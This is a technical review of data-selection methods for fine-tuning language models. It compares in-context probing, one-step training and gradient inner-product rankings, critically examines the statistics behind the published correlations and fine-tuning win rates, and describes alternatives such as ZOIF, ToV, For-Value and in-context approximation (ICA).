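Averaging the scores instead of counting them solves this problem only if c is the same for every target, and nothing in the argument suggests that it is. For example, c could be 0.8 for one target and 1.2 for another. If a step on A gives −1.0 and −2.0, and a step on B gives −1.5 and −1.6, A has the better average, −1.5 against −1.55. The one-shot scores are then −0.8 and −2.4 for A, and −1.2 and −1.92 for B. B now has the better average, −1.56 against −1.6, even though the order on each target is unchanged.

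Proportional log-likelihoods are also hard to reconcile with a small training step. Suppose a target's one-shot score varies from −1 to −2 depending on the example in the prompt. To be proportional, the log-likelihoods after a training step must also vary by a factor of two. But a step small enough for the Taylor expansion to be accurate might only move them between −1.999 and −2.001.

A better assumption would be that the gains are proportional:

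probing gain = k × (one-step score), with k > 0

This preserves both the order and the sign for each target. Jiao and colleagues arrive at the same formula, but it doesn't follow from their assumptions. In their appendix, they subtract the zero-shot score from both sides of a proportionality, which is valid only when c is 1.

If the gains were proportional, putting an example in the prompt would improve a target's answer exactly when a training step on that example did. Each example would therefore improve the same share of targets under both methods, and the two rankings would have a correlation of 1. Average gains across targets could still differ, since k might vary from target to target.

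### Agreement on instruction data and on other data

In the published version, Jiao and colleagues measured all three correlations with two models, Pythia-1b and Llama-3.2-3B. The targets were always 100 examples from Alpaca. The training examples came from one of four pools:

- Alpaca itself, with about 52,000 instructions and responses.
- QA, with 9,000 short questions and answers, such as the age of the heroine of "Catching Fire".
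- DocQA, with 8,000 questions that come with a passage to read, such as one about Napoleon's clothes.
- Pretraining text, with 25,000 pieces of 256 tokens each, including part of a gardening writer's blog.

They scored every example in a pool with each method and computed the Spearman correlations between the rankings. Probing and one-step training scored each example by the share of targets it improved. The preprint describes averaging the inner product over the targets, so comparisons between the inner product and the other two methods compare a mean with a share.

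| Training pool | Model | Probing and one-step | One-step and inner product | Probing and inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Pythia-1b | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Alpaca | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| QA | Pythia-1b | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| QA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| DocQA | Pythia-1b | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| DocQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Pretraining text | Pythia-1b | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
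| Pretraining text | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

On Alpaca, probing and the inner product agree fairly well. Everywhere else, they barely agree. Jiao and colleagues note that every correlation is statistically significant, but with 25,000 examples, any correlation above about 0.012 would be. A correlation of 0.07 passes that test but is still useless for choosing data.

They conclude that the argument fails at the link between probing and the training step, which is clearly right for the three other pools. In those pools, the one-step score still correlates with the inner product at 0.63 to 0.88, but its correlation with probing never exceeds 0.26. Proportional gains would give a correlation of 1, and none of the eight correlations between probing and one-step training is close to that.

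For Llama on Alpaca, the correlation between the one-step score and the inner product is 0.57, the lowest in its column, even though this is the link with a proof. The proof covers one target at a time, but the one-step score counts how many of the 100 targets improve, while the inner product is averaged over them. This difference could account for much of the low correlation. The preprint mentions another possible cause, which is that some one-step scores on Pythia bunched close to 1, meaning that a step on the example improved nearly every target. Bunched scores are hard to rank because tiny differences decide the order. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model may affect the bunching.

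Agreement on Alpaca was also lower for Llama than for Pythia in all three comparisons. Two models are too few to show that agreement falls with model size, but both are small by current standards, and the results give no reason to expect better agreement in larger models.

The experiment confounds task with dataset. Alpaca is the only pool of instructions, and it also supplied the targets, so its examples share the targets' format, typical length and style of answer as well as their task. An instruction set from another source would help separate the two. The published table's caption lists UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, among the training sets, but the table has no results for it.

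The Bayesian account of in-context learning may explain why agreement collapses on other data. If the model uses a prompt example mainly to infer what sort of task comes next, a trivia question with a three-word answer will mislead it when it has to score a long response. The size of that effect may have little to do with the direction of the example's gradient. This explanation is untested, but it would explain why agreement depends so heavily on the kind of task.

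Each correlation also covers only one pool. Someone who builds a training set usually draws from several, and the main question might be whether to take more instructions or more web text. Two methods could rank the examples within Alpaca similarly and still disagree about whether Alpaca is better than DocQA.

### How alike the top of the two rankings is

In the preprint, Jiao and colleagues also compared the Alpaca examples that had a probing score above 0.8 with the same number of examples from the top of the inner-product ranking. The two sets shared 71% of their examples. But 20,513 examples, or 39% of the dataset, scored above 0.8, so two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 39%.

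The 71% overlap adds little information beyond the rank correlation of 0.73. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, the overlap at this cut-off would be about 72%. Under the same assumption, the overlap would fall to about a third for the top 792 examples, which is the number that scored above 0.9.

Both versions of the paper list each method's five best training examples for a single target, a request to create an array of the first ten prime numbers. Both methods rank the target itself first, which was in the training pool because the targets came from Alpaca. The other four examples are different in each list.

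| Rank | Probing | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target itself | The target itself |
| 2 | Print all primes up to 100 | Find three numbers in an array with a given sum |
| 3 | Generate a random string of letters | Sort an array of numbers |
| 4 | Generate a random password | Sort an array with selection sort |
| 5 | Find the largest number in an array | Detect whether a string contains a number |

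Jiao and colleagues point to the similar subject matter, and both lists do contain small programming tasks. However, all five responses in the probing list begin with "Here is a" or "Here is an", as the target's answer does. In the inner-product list, only the target and the fourth example begin that way. Generating a random password is unrelated to prime numbers, but its answer has the same opening. One target is very weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if probing scores examples higher partly because the model can copy their wording.

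### Does the agreement run through a training step?

In the preprint, Jiao and colleagues raise a good objection to their own result. Probing and the inner product might each pick out generally good examples for unrelated reasons, even if prompting is nothing like a gradient step. They respond that the one-step score correlates with both.

This isn't enough to answer the objection. If the methods share only a tendency to rank good examples above broken ones, any third measure of quality would also correlate with both. A better test is whether the one-step score accounts for the agreement between the other two.

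The table gives some reason to doubt it. One-step training sits between probing and the inner product in the chain, so probing ought to agree better with one-step training than with the inner product. On Alpaca it agrees better with the inner product, at 0.73 against 0.61 on Pythia and 0.54 against 0.36 on Llama. If probing and the inner product agreed only because both agree with the one-step score, their correlation should be about the product of the correlations for the two links. That product is 0.61 × 0.78 = 0.48 on Pythia and 0.36 × 0.57 = 0.21 on Llama, much lower than the measured values.

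A partial correlation makes this more precise. It measures how far two scores still agree after removing whatever a third score can predict about each. Write r(P, G) for the correlation between probing and the gradient inner product, r(P, S) for probing and the one-step score, and r(S, G) for the one-step score and the inner product. Then:

partial correlation = [r(P, G) − r(P, S) × r(S, G)] / √[(1 − r(P, S)²)(1 − r(S, G)²)]

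For Pythia on Alpaca, the partial correlation is (0.73 − 0.476) / 0.496, or about 0.51. For Llama it is (0.54 − 0.205) / 0.767, or about 0.44. If the chain ran entirely through the training step, both values would be near zero, so a good part of the agreement may be unrelated to the proposed mechanism. Jiao and colleagues don't report partial correlations. These are calculated from their rounded figures, but rounding can't change them much.

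The main caveat is that the one-step score is noisy. It counts improvements over only 100 targets, many of its values bunch together, and rounding error can determine the sign of a very small change. A noisy score used in place of the true effect of a training step will fail to account for some of the agreement that the true effect would explain.

For noise alone to explain the gap, the score's reliability (the correlation between two independent measurements of it) would have to be about 0.476/0.73 = 0.65 on Pythia and 0.205/0.54 = 0.38 on Llama. The Pythia figure is plausible, but the Llama figure is low, given that the same model's one-step score correlated at 0.88 with the inner product on DocQA, which requires a reliability of at least 0.77. The score would have to be far noisier on Alpaca than on DocQA. That could happen if nearly all Alpaca examples improve nearly all Alpaca targets,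 because the ranking would then depend on small differences.

Measuring the size of each change as well as its sign would help considerably to settle this, and so would repeating the one-step runs at several learning rates. Until then, the Alpaca results support the claim that the two rankings are similar, but they support the explanation much less strongly.

### Content similarity

Jiao and colleagues next varied how similar in content the training examples were to the targets. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which represents the tokens of two texts as vectors using BERT, an older language model, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. They measured the correlations in groups of 500 examples.

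When the training examples and targets came from the same dataset, probing and the inner product agreed less as BERTScore fell. This happened on Alpaca with both models, and on QA and DocQA with Pythia. Agreement between the one-step score and the inner product stayed high and changed little, so the weak link was again the one between prompting and training. A correlation over 500 examples has a sampling error of about 0.045, so small differences between neighbouring groups can't be distinguished from noise, but the overall trend may be real.

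The same-dataset results for QA and DocQA show that the agreement isn't unique to Alpaca. The two methods rank QA examples very differently for Alpaca targets, but they agree for similar QA targets.

When the tasks differed, as with Alpaca targets and training examples from the other pools, agreement was no better among the examples whose content was most similar to the target's, as measured by BERTScore. For example, if the target is an instruction to write code, probing is apparently no more reliable for scoring a trivia question about prime numbers than one about Napoleon.

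This limits the proxy's usefulness. Probing is most reliable for training examples that resemble the targets in both task and content, but these are also the easiest to find by simpler methods. A developer could rank the pool by BERTScore, which takes one small model and no prompting. Jiao and colleagues don't report how closely that ranking would match the inner product, so it is unclear how much probing adds. Gradients are most valuable for finding examples that look unlike the target but still help with it, and probing is a poor substitute there.

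### Regression problems with separate controls for task and input

"Task" and "content" are loosely defined for text, so Jiao and colleagues turned to linear regression, where both can be controlled exactly. They used a transformer with 9.5 million parameters that Garg and colleagues had trained only on linear regression problems. Each problem has a hidden weight vector w, and the output for an input vector x is y = w · x. Here w is the task and x is the content.

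They ran two experiments, both with a target input x' and a target rule w':

- To vary the task, they drew random inputs and set the cosine similarity between w and w'.
- To vary the content, they kept w equal to w' and set the cosine similarity between each x and x'.

The similarities ran from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with extra values at 0.99 and 0.999. The researchers generated 1,200 prompts for each pairing of a target input and a target rule, and repeated this with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 demonstrations per prompt.

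Unlike in the language experiments, the probing score here is the reduction in squared error when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Its size matters as well as its sign, which removes the problems with counting. But there is no one-step score, so the experiment can show that probing and the inner product diverge without showing which link is responsible.

With one demonstration and the same rule, the two scores agreed well unless the inputs were dissimilar. They agreed poorly when the rules differed. Jiao and colleagues consider this the same pattern as in the language data, which is broadly right.

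However, the test of task similarity used random inputs, and two random vectors in many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. In 20 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.2. Dissimilar inputs, as well as different rules, may therefore have contributed to the poor agreement in that test. Consistent with this, in a third experiment that varied both, the scores agreed better when the inputs were more alike, even though the rules differed.

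This is the opposite of the language result, where similar content didn't compensate for a different task, probably because "content" means different things in the two settings. In regression, the similarity of x and x' determines how much knowing y helps to predict y', and it doesn't help at all if the inputs are at right angles. BERTScore measures shared vocabulary and subject matter, and two texts can share both while neither helps to predict the other. The regression study therefore can't show when similar text will make the proxy work.

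The simplest version of regression also shows how the scores can diverge even if prompting does perform a gradient step. Suppose that the model predicts 0 without a demonstration, and that one demonstration acts as a gradient step on a linear rule, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The new prediction p is a learning rate times y(x · x'). The reduction in squared error is:

y'² − (y' − p)² = 2y'p − p²

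For a linear model starting from zero, the gradient inner product is proportional to y'p. It ranks demonstrations in the same order as the reduction in squared error while p is small, but the rankings differ once p² is large enough to matter. If y' is 1, predictions of 0.5 and 1.5 each reduce the squared error by 0.75, while a prediction of 3 increases it by 3. The inner product still ranks the demonstration that produces the prediction of 3 highest.

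When the rule is shared and the inputs are similar, y is close to y', so the prediction is unlikely to overshoot this badly. Overshooting becomes common under a different rule, because y can then be several times as large as y'. This is only a sketch of what may happen in the real transformer, whose gradients involve all 9.5 million parameters. It still shows a weakness in the whole argument, because the Taylor expansion requires a small step and no one controls the size of the step that a prompt example corresponds to.

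### From one demonstration to forty

The scores stopped agreeing as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 40. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the two methods may value a group of examples differently from the same examples taken one at a time.

Gradients add up, so the inner product for a group is the sum of the inner products of its members, and a second copy of an example contributes as much as the first. In a prompt, however, a second copy may add almost nothing. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), on choosing prompt examples, makes a related criticism of methods that score each example independently, pointing out that performance can depend on how the examples in a prompt interact.

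Regression problems also have a performance ceiling that would produce the same result. If the inputs have 20 dimensions, 20 independent demonstrations determine the rule exactly, and a good learner can predict any output of that rule. Every prompt with 40 demonstrations would then reduce the error by nearly the same amount, whichever inputs it contained, so the probing scores would be almost tied. In that case, the loss of agreement would be weaker evidence about groups of text examples, which rarely determine an answer so completely.

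The results support using probing only to score examples one at a time, but data selection always chooses a group. In both versions of their paper, Jiao and colleagues call comparing groups an important open problem.

### Ten GPU-hours against ninety

The practical case for probing is that it takes less computation. Jiao and colleagues report that Alpaca took 10 GPU-hours with probing and 90 with the inner product, but these figures depend heavily on how the gradients were computed.

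They averaged the inner product over the targets, which should have made it quick to compute. The average of many dot products with the same vector equals a single dot product with the average:

average of ∇L(z') · ∇L(z) over all targets = (average of ∇L(z')) · ∇L(z)

*ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compute influence on a whole target set. It combines the 100 target gradients into one vector, so each training example needs one gradient and one dot product.

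The 90 hours equal 6.2 seconds per training example, which is very long for the gradient of a short instruction in a model of this size. The 10 hours of probing equal about 7 milliseconds per evaluation. If a gradient takes as much computation as three evaluations, the gradients of all 52,002 training examples would take about 18 minutes at that speed. Separate gradients are harder to batch than evaluations, so the real time would be longer, but it shouldn't approach 90 hours. Most probably the code repeated work for every pair, or most of the time went to moving large gradients in and out of memory.

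The argument that probing saves memory is stronger. Computing a gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every layer. He and colleagues cite a measurement on a 13-billion-parameter model in which this took more than 12 times the memory of a forward pass, the ordinary run that produces a model's predictions. A small GPU may therefore have enough memory to run a model but not to compute its gradients.

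But several newer methods also avoid computing a gradient for each training example, and they don't rely on the idea that prompting imitates training. *ZOIF* works in three stages:

1. It estimates the average target gradient by shifting the parameters slightly in random directions and recording how the loss changes.
2. It uses more evaluations of the same kind to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and that gradient. The result is a direction in the space of parameters.
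3. It shifts the parameters a little way along this direction and measures how much the loss on each training example changes.

The last stage needs two evaluations per training example, or about 104,000 for Alpaca, compared with 5.2 million for probing with 100 targets. Finding the direction takes additional evaluations, and the estimate is rough because a model has far more parameters than the number of random directions anyone can try. He and colleagues report that the method selected data about as well as the gradient-based methods they compared it with, in similar time and with much less memory.

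*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses a simpler method. It trains on the targets once and checks which training examples become easier to predict. This is justified because the inner product is symmetric, so to first order a small training step on a target changes the loss on a training example by as much as a step on the training example would change the loss on the target. The method needs ordinary training on a small target set, but no separate gradient for each training example. It relies on the Taylor expansion, the sounder half of Jiao and colleagues' argument, and not on the half that failed outside Alpaca.

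*For-Value* (2025) needs only one forward pass for each text. It compares two texts using the model's last internal representations of them and its prediction errors on them, which together make up the gradient of the final layer. In the paper's own tests, the method matched existing ones at finding influential and mislabelled examples. However, it is designed for fine-tuning data, and its assumptions may not hold in pretraining.

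| Method | Evaluations for Alpaca with 100 targets | Assumes that prompting acts like training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 5.2 million | Yes | Likelihoods of supplied text |
| He and colleagues | About 104,000, plus those needed to find the direction | No | Ability to change the parameters |
| *Train on Validation (ToV)* | About 104,000, plus training on the targets | No | Ability to train the model |
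| *For-Value* | About 52,000 | No | Last-layer representations |

All three alternatives need access to the model's internals, so only probing works for a model whose parameters are secret, and only if the company supplies likelihoods. Jiao and colleagues leave open how to check whether such a model's probing scores agree with its gradients.

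## Fine-tuning on the examples each ranking selects

Two rankings can disagree in detail and still be equally good for choosing training data. Researchers compare their usefulness with a downstream test, in which they fine-tune a separate copy of a model on the examples each ranking selects and see which copy performs better.

Most of the tests below use AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The fine-tuned model and a fixed opponent both respond to each instruction, and a strong language model judges which response is better. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the fine-tuned model wins.

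With 805 instructions, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the errors are independent, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same instructions reduces this error somewhat. These figures don't include the randomness of training or any bias in the judge.

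### Nuggets on Alpaca

Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on groups of Alpaca examples with different probing scores. They compared the resulting models with text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's responses.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probing score up to 0.5 | 9,542 | 10.96% |
| Above 0.5 | 42,460 | 26.06% |
| Above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.48% |
| Above 0.85 | 619 | 28.20% |
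| All of Alpaca | 52,002 | 25.43% |

Fine-tuning on the examples above 0.8, about 14% of the dataset, gave a score 7 points higher than fine-tuning on the full dataset, a difference of about three standard errors. The paper's abstract instead highlights the top 1%, the 619 examples above 0.85, which it says "substantially" outperform the full dataset, but they lead by only 2.8 points, well within the margin of error. On MT-Bench, a second benchmark where GPT-4 rates responses out of ten, the top 1% scored 4.87 and the full dataset 4.83.

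The best evidence for the ranking is that fine-tuning on the group above 0.8 gives three times the win rate of fine-tuning on the lowest group, which is similar in size. However, the lowest group includes the examples with empty or broken responses, which a much simpler filter could remove. A random subset of about 7,500 examples would have been a fairer comparison than the full dataset, but the results don't include one.

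Response length may also explain some of the gain, since automatic judges tend to favour longer responses. The model trained on the examples above 0.8 wrote responses 31% longer than the model trained on all the examples. But length can't explain all of it, because the model trained on the top 1% wrote even longer responses and won less often.

The groups also differ greatly in size, which makes the drop in performance above 0.9 hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues used their 100 clustered targets, the win rate was 34.25% for examples above 0.8 but 17.35% for those above 0.9, lower than for the full dataset. On FLANv2, a collection of language tasks, training on the 321 examples above 0.9 gave 26% accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would give 25%. Training on the 1,361 examples at or below 0.5 gave 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that doing well on this test takes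 more training examples. But LLaMA2 did about as well with only the 87 Alpaca examples above 0.9 (a 27.1% win rate) as with all 52,002 (26.5%).

Ni and colleagues saw a similar decline with Llama2-7B. With the targets they had chosen using a reward model, the top 1% of Alpaca gave a win rate of 17.1% and the top 5% gave 24.5%. The top half of the ranking beat the bottom half by 3.1 points with these targets, but lost by 2.9 points with 100 random targets. Neither gap is statistically clear, but a ranking isn't much use for selection if its bottom half does as well as its top half.

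### Probing and the inner product on Pythia-1b

Jiao and colleagues used the same design to compare probing with the gradient inner product. They used Pythia-1b to score the Alpaca examples against the 100 clustered targets, then split them into groups by probing score. For each group, they took the same number of examples from the inner-product ranking, and they fine-tuned Pythia-1b on each set. GPT-4 Turbo compared each fine-tuned model with Pythia-1b before fine-tuning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

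In the preprint, they trained on every example in a group. With three passes over the data in batches of 64, this meant about 37 updates for the smallest group and 2,200 for the largest. In the published version, Jiao and colleagues drew 700 examples at random from each group, which gives about 33 updates every time and removes differences in quantity. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Probing score | Examples in group (preprint) | Preprint, probing | Preprint, inner product | Published, probing | Published, inner product |
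|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 4,186 | 56.51 | 56.31 | 56.65 | 54.54 |
| Above 0.5 | 47,816 | 64.75 | 58.88 | 62.12 | 62.09 |
| Above 0.8 | 20,513 | 65.60 | 64.17 | 61.42 | 64.02 |
| Above 0.85 | 8,012 | 64.75 | 63.75 | 62.26 | 62.98 |
| Above 0.9 | 792 | 53.51 | 54.20 | 51.77 | 56.00 |

They conclude that the two methods select data of similar value. In the published version, the gaps between the methods range from 0.03 to 4.2 points, and none reaches two standard errors. These results are consistent with equal performance but don't rule out a useful difference. For the examples above 0.8, the inner product could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better than probing.

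The only large gap is the 5.9 points in the preprint's above-0.5 row, and it is probably a mistake. Each method's training set there contains 47,816 of the 52,002 Alpaca examples, so the two sets must share at least 91% of their examples, however the rankings differ. The inner-product row has the same win rate, 54.33%, for three of AlpacaEval's five groups of instructions, which looks like a copying error. The probing row's five results average about 63.3%, not the printed 64.75%.

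A more serious problem is that neither ranking clearly beats random selection. The examples above 0.5 make up 92% of Alpaca, so 700 random examples from that group are nearly a random sample of the whole dataset. Fine-tuning on them gave a win rate of 62% with both methods. Choosing only from examples above 0.8 changed the win rate by −0.7 points for probing and +1.9 points for the inner product, neither distinguishable from zero. These results don't reproduce the 7-point gain that Li and colleagues found. If selecting from the top of either ranking has no measurable benefit, equal results are weak evidence that the two rankings select equally well.

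Both rankings were useful for identifying data to avoid. Fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked group instead of the near-random sample reduced the win rate by 5.5 points for probing and 7.6 points for the inner product. Any sensible measure of quality might do the same, since the broken examples are easy to recognise.

This test would also have trouble detecting a real difference between two training sets, because the fine-tuned models had little opportunity to diverge. They received only about 33 updates, and Jiao and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0000002, a hundredth of the one Li and colleagues used.

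### The decline above 0.9

In the published version, models fine-tuned on examples scoring above 0.9 did worse than those fine-tuned on examples scoring above 0.8, by 9.7 points for probing and 8.0 for the inner product. Both declines exceed three standard errors. The model fine-tuned on the examples that probing scored above 0.9 reached 51.77%, which was barely better than no fine-tuning and worse than the 56.65% from the lowest-scoring group. Every model had 700 training examples, so training set size can't explain the declines.

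Errors in the scores don't explain it either. With 100 targets, some examples will score above 0.9 by chance, but their true scores would mostly be only a little lower. That would make the group resemble the examples above 0.85, which did well.

Redundancy is a more plausible cause. To score above 0.9, an example has to raise the likelihood of the answers to more than 90 of the 100 targets, which Li and colleagues chose to be as varied as possible. Knowledge of prime numbers or sorting won't help with that many different tasks, so these examples probably teach something that most Alpaca responses have in common, such as a typical opening, tone or layout. Hundreds of examples that teach the same style may add little beyond the first few, while a more mixed set also teaches the model how to handle different requests. The five examples that probing ranked highest for the prime-number target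 fit this explanation, because their responses all open with almost the same words.

Near-copies also get similar inner-product scores, which may be why the top group under that method did worse too. It still slightly outperformed the lowest group.

Another possible explanation, besides redundancy, is that the top examples have unusually long or short responses, and a model that learned to write such responses might do badly with the judge. Redundancy could be tested by fine-tuning on the 700 most varied examples above 0.8 and, separately, on 700 that closely resemble one another. If redundancy is the cause, the varied set should do much better, even when both sets have the same average score and response length.

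### Equal performance from different rankings

A downstream test can't establish that two rankings agree, because even opposite rankings can select examples with nearly the same content. Suppose A and A′ are near-copies about capital cities, and B and B′ are near-copies about sorting numbers. One method ranks them A, B, B′, A′, and the other ranks them in reverse, A′, B′, B, A. If we fine-tune one model on each method's top two examples, the first model gets A and B and the second gets A′ and B′. The two models would be almost identical, even though the rankings have a Spearman correlation of −1.

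The two versions of the Pythia experiment have different problems. In the preprint, the probing and inner-product sets above 0.8 shared 71% of their examples. This overlap would make the models trained on them similar even if one method had chosen the rest of its examples badly.

In the published version, the two training sets had very little in common. If the groups above 0.8 had the same sizes and overlap as in the preprint, random draws of 700 from each would share only about 17 examples. The models still performed about equally well. This suggests that performance depended on the general character of the data rather than on the particular examples that a ranking is meant to identify.

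In another case, Ni and colleagues used three scoring models to select the top 30% of Alpaca. The selected sets overlapped only partly, but the models fine-tuned on them had win rates of 21.4%, 21.0% and 23.0%, which are too close to tell apart.

A downstream test also doesn't measure the order of the examples within the selected set. It can't show whether two methods agree on the best example or the best ten, or on which of two examples is more helpful, as pairwise agreement would. The order matters little to a developer who only wants a good training set, but a great deal to someone tracing the source of one answer or dividing a payment among contributors.

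### Putting the targets in the prompt

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, reverse the roles of training examples and targets in probing. Their method, in-context approximation (ICA), puts the targets in the prompt and measures the effect on the training example. It scores each training example with only two evaluations, one with the targets and one without.

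The reversal comes from Bayes' rule. Let T be the target set, which they call the holdout set, and D the data the model has already learned from. Write p(z | D) for the probability that a model trained on D gives to the answer in z, and p(T | D) for the probability it gives to all the answers in T. If training is treated as Bayesian updating, the joint probability of both sets of answers can be split up in two ways:

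p(T | D) × p(z | D, T) = p(z | D) × p(T | D, z)

Take logarithms, rearrange, and write the result in terms of losses:

(loss on T now) − (loss on T after training on z) = (loss on z now) − (loss on z after training on T)

A developer wants to know the left side, but computing it requires training a separate model for each candidate z. The right side requires training only one model, on T, which can then score every candidate.

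The derivation assumes that a question without its answer gives no information about the answers to other questions. It also treats a trained network as an ideal Bayesian learner, so the equation is only approximate for real models. The paper's version has a minus sign in front of the current loss on T where there should be a plus, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the term is the same for every candidate.

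The right side still changes as D grows, because the model would have to learn from D and T together each time. Mindermann and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with the reducible holdout loss, or RHO-Loss, which uses a single reference model trained on T alone:

RHO-Loss score of z = (loss on z now) − (loss on z under the reference model)

Suppose a useful example has a loss of 2.0 under the current model and 1.2 under the reference model, so it scores 0.8, the difference. A mislabelled example might have a loss of 5.0 under both models, and one that the current model has already learned might have a loss of 0.1 under both, so each scores zero. Ranking by current loss alone would put the mislabelled example first.

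Zhang and colleagues replace the reference model with a prompt:

ICA score of z = (loss on z now) − (loss on z with T in the prompt)

Like probing, this step depends on the implicit gradient descent hypothesis, and the paper cites Dai and colleagues as motivation. The Bayesian derivation justifies swapping T and z, but not replacing training with prompting.

### The same symmetry in the gradients

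The gradient inner product is symmetric, so a training example and T can swap roles, and *Train on Validation (ToV)* relies on this symmetry. Therefore, if putting T in the prompt acted like a small gradient step on T, the ICA score would rank training examples in the same order as the inner product.

Adding the inverse Hessian preserves the symmetry, since the Hessian is symmetric. The symmetry fails for larger steps because the second-order term depends on the curvature of the loss being measured, and the loss on z can curve quite differently from the loss on T.

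Prompting has no such guarantee, because training does not force a language model's probabilities to be consistent with one another. If they were fully consistent, putting z in the prompt would raise the log-likelihood of z' by as much as putting z' in the prompt would raise that of z. Probing and ICA can therefore give different rankings even with a single target, and counting improved targets instead of adding up the gains makes different rankings more likely.

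### How ICA works in practice

A target set of thousands of examples won't fit in a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues use an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors, to find the three targets most similar to each training example, and put only those in the prompt. This may make the approximation more accurate, because prompting and gradients agree best when the examples are similar. But each training example then has its own small target set, so scores for different training examples no longer measure effects on the same targets.

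They use the scores to weight the training examples instead of discarding any. Within each batch, the weight is:

weight of z = (score of z − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If three examples score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, their weights are 0, 0.3 and 1. Fine-tuning multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. By default, the scores are computed with the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed.

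They tested the method on two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they used DPO and SimPO, which train on pairs of responses where people or a model preferred one to the other. There were four main datasets:

- Alpaca, with targets from a cleaned version of the same data.
- Yahoo Answers, with questions about sports as targets.
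- UltraFeedback, a set of response pairs, with highly rated pairs as targets.
- SHP-2, a collection of preferences from online forums, with baking as the target subject.

The judge, GPT-4o, chose the response closer to the dataset's own answer in content, length and style. The table gives the range of ICA's win rates for each kind of training across the four models and two datasets.

| Training | Against no weighting | Against RHO-Loss | Against probing |
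|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71–85% | 47–54% | 57–67% |
| DPO | 61–80% | 47–57% | 54–60% |
| SimPO | 62–94% | 46–51% | 50–58% |

ICA clearly beat unweighted training and roughly matched RHO-Loss, although it was slightly behind RHO-Loss in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Its win rate against probing was 49.6% in one of the 24, although Zhang and colleagues say that it beat probing in every setting.

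A model can raise these win rates by imitating the target set without giving better answers. Sports answers on Yahoo average 62 tokens, against 86 for the rest, and the weighted models learned to give shorter answers. The judge's instructions reward this directly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the test answers and doesn't rely on a judge, shows a similar pattern. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 16.7 without weighting, 14.9 with probing, 11.5 with RHO-Loss and 11.2 with ICA.

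Another concern is that the training data in the main experiments includes the targets. On Yahoo, they are the only sports examples. When the method scores one of them, the most similar target is the example itself, and the published procedure has no step to exclude it. The model could then copy the answer from its prompt, which would give the example a very high score whether or not prompting resembles training.

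Zhang and colleagues repeated the Yahoo experiment with the targets removed from the training data. ICA still won 89% and 87% of comparisons with unweighted training on the two 8-billion-parameter models, and 71% and 67% of those with probing, so its benefit doesn't depend on having the targets in the training data. Fine-tuning on only the 3,000 targets was also a strong alternative, with a perplexity of 12.4 on the Llama model, lower than probing on the full dataset.

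The comparison with probing isn't entirely fair. Zhang and colleagues used the average change in loss instead of the share of targets that improve. Their formula also covers the whole target set, which for Yahoo would take about 300 million evaluations. The scoring time they report, 2,000 seconds on four GPUs, is far too short for that, so they probably tested each training example on only a handful of targets. A fuller version might have done better but would have taken much longer.

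The largest practical benefit came from a test in which the worked solutions in 40% of the training examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were deliberately corrupted. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this data lowered its accuracy from 75.3% to 52.8%. With ICA weights, accuracy was 80.0%, close to the 81.9% reached by fine-tuning on undamaged data. With probing weights it was 72.4%, lower than before fine-tuning.

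### Cost and failure cases

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Yahoo, ICA took about 800 seconds to score the data, which added 1.5% to the fine-tuning time. Probing added 4%, and RHO-Loss added about 10%, mostly to train its reference model.

Prompts with one, five or ten targets did worse than prompts with three, winning between 43% and 48% of direct comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional targets in the longer prompts were less relevant. This is reasonable, but if the prompt imitated training on the target set, we might expect more targets to make the imitation closer. Updating the scores during training helped slightly, with five updates winning 53% of comparisons against one.

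The method has two main limitations. If the target set is noisy or unrepresentative, the method will favour the wrong data, and the model may do badly on new questions even though it seems to match the targets. The method is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, where the model generates new training data as it learns, because every new example would need a score.

Results from a single training run also need some caution. In the main experiment on Yahoo, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ICA won 66.9% of comparisons with probing and 54.0% with RHO-Loss. Over three further runs with different random seeds, it averaged 62.6% and 49.9%, so the advantage over probing remained but the small advantage over RHO-Loss disappeared.

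### ICA against gradient-based selection

Zhang and colleagues also compared ICA with LESS and with GREATS, a gradient method that selects examples from each batch during training. For these tests they stopped weighting the examples and followed each rival's own procedure, so ICA selected the top 5% of the data against LESS and half of each batch against GREATS. On Yahoo, ICA won between 50.9% and 52.0% of the comparisons. On the damaged maths data, the accuracies were:

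| Selection | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, top 5% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| ICA, top 5% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
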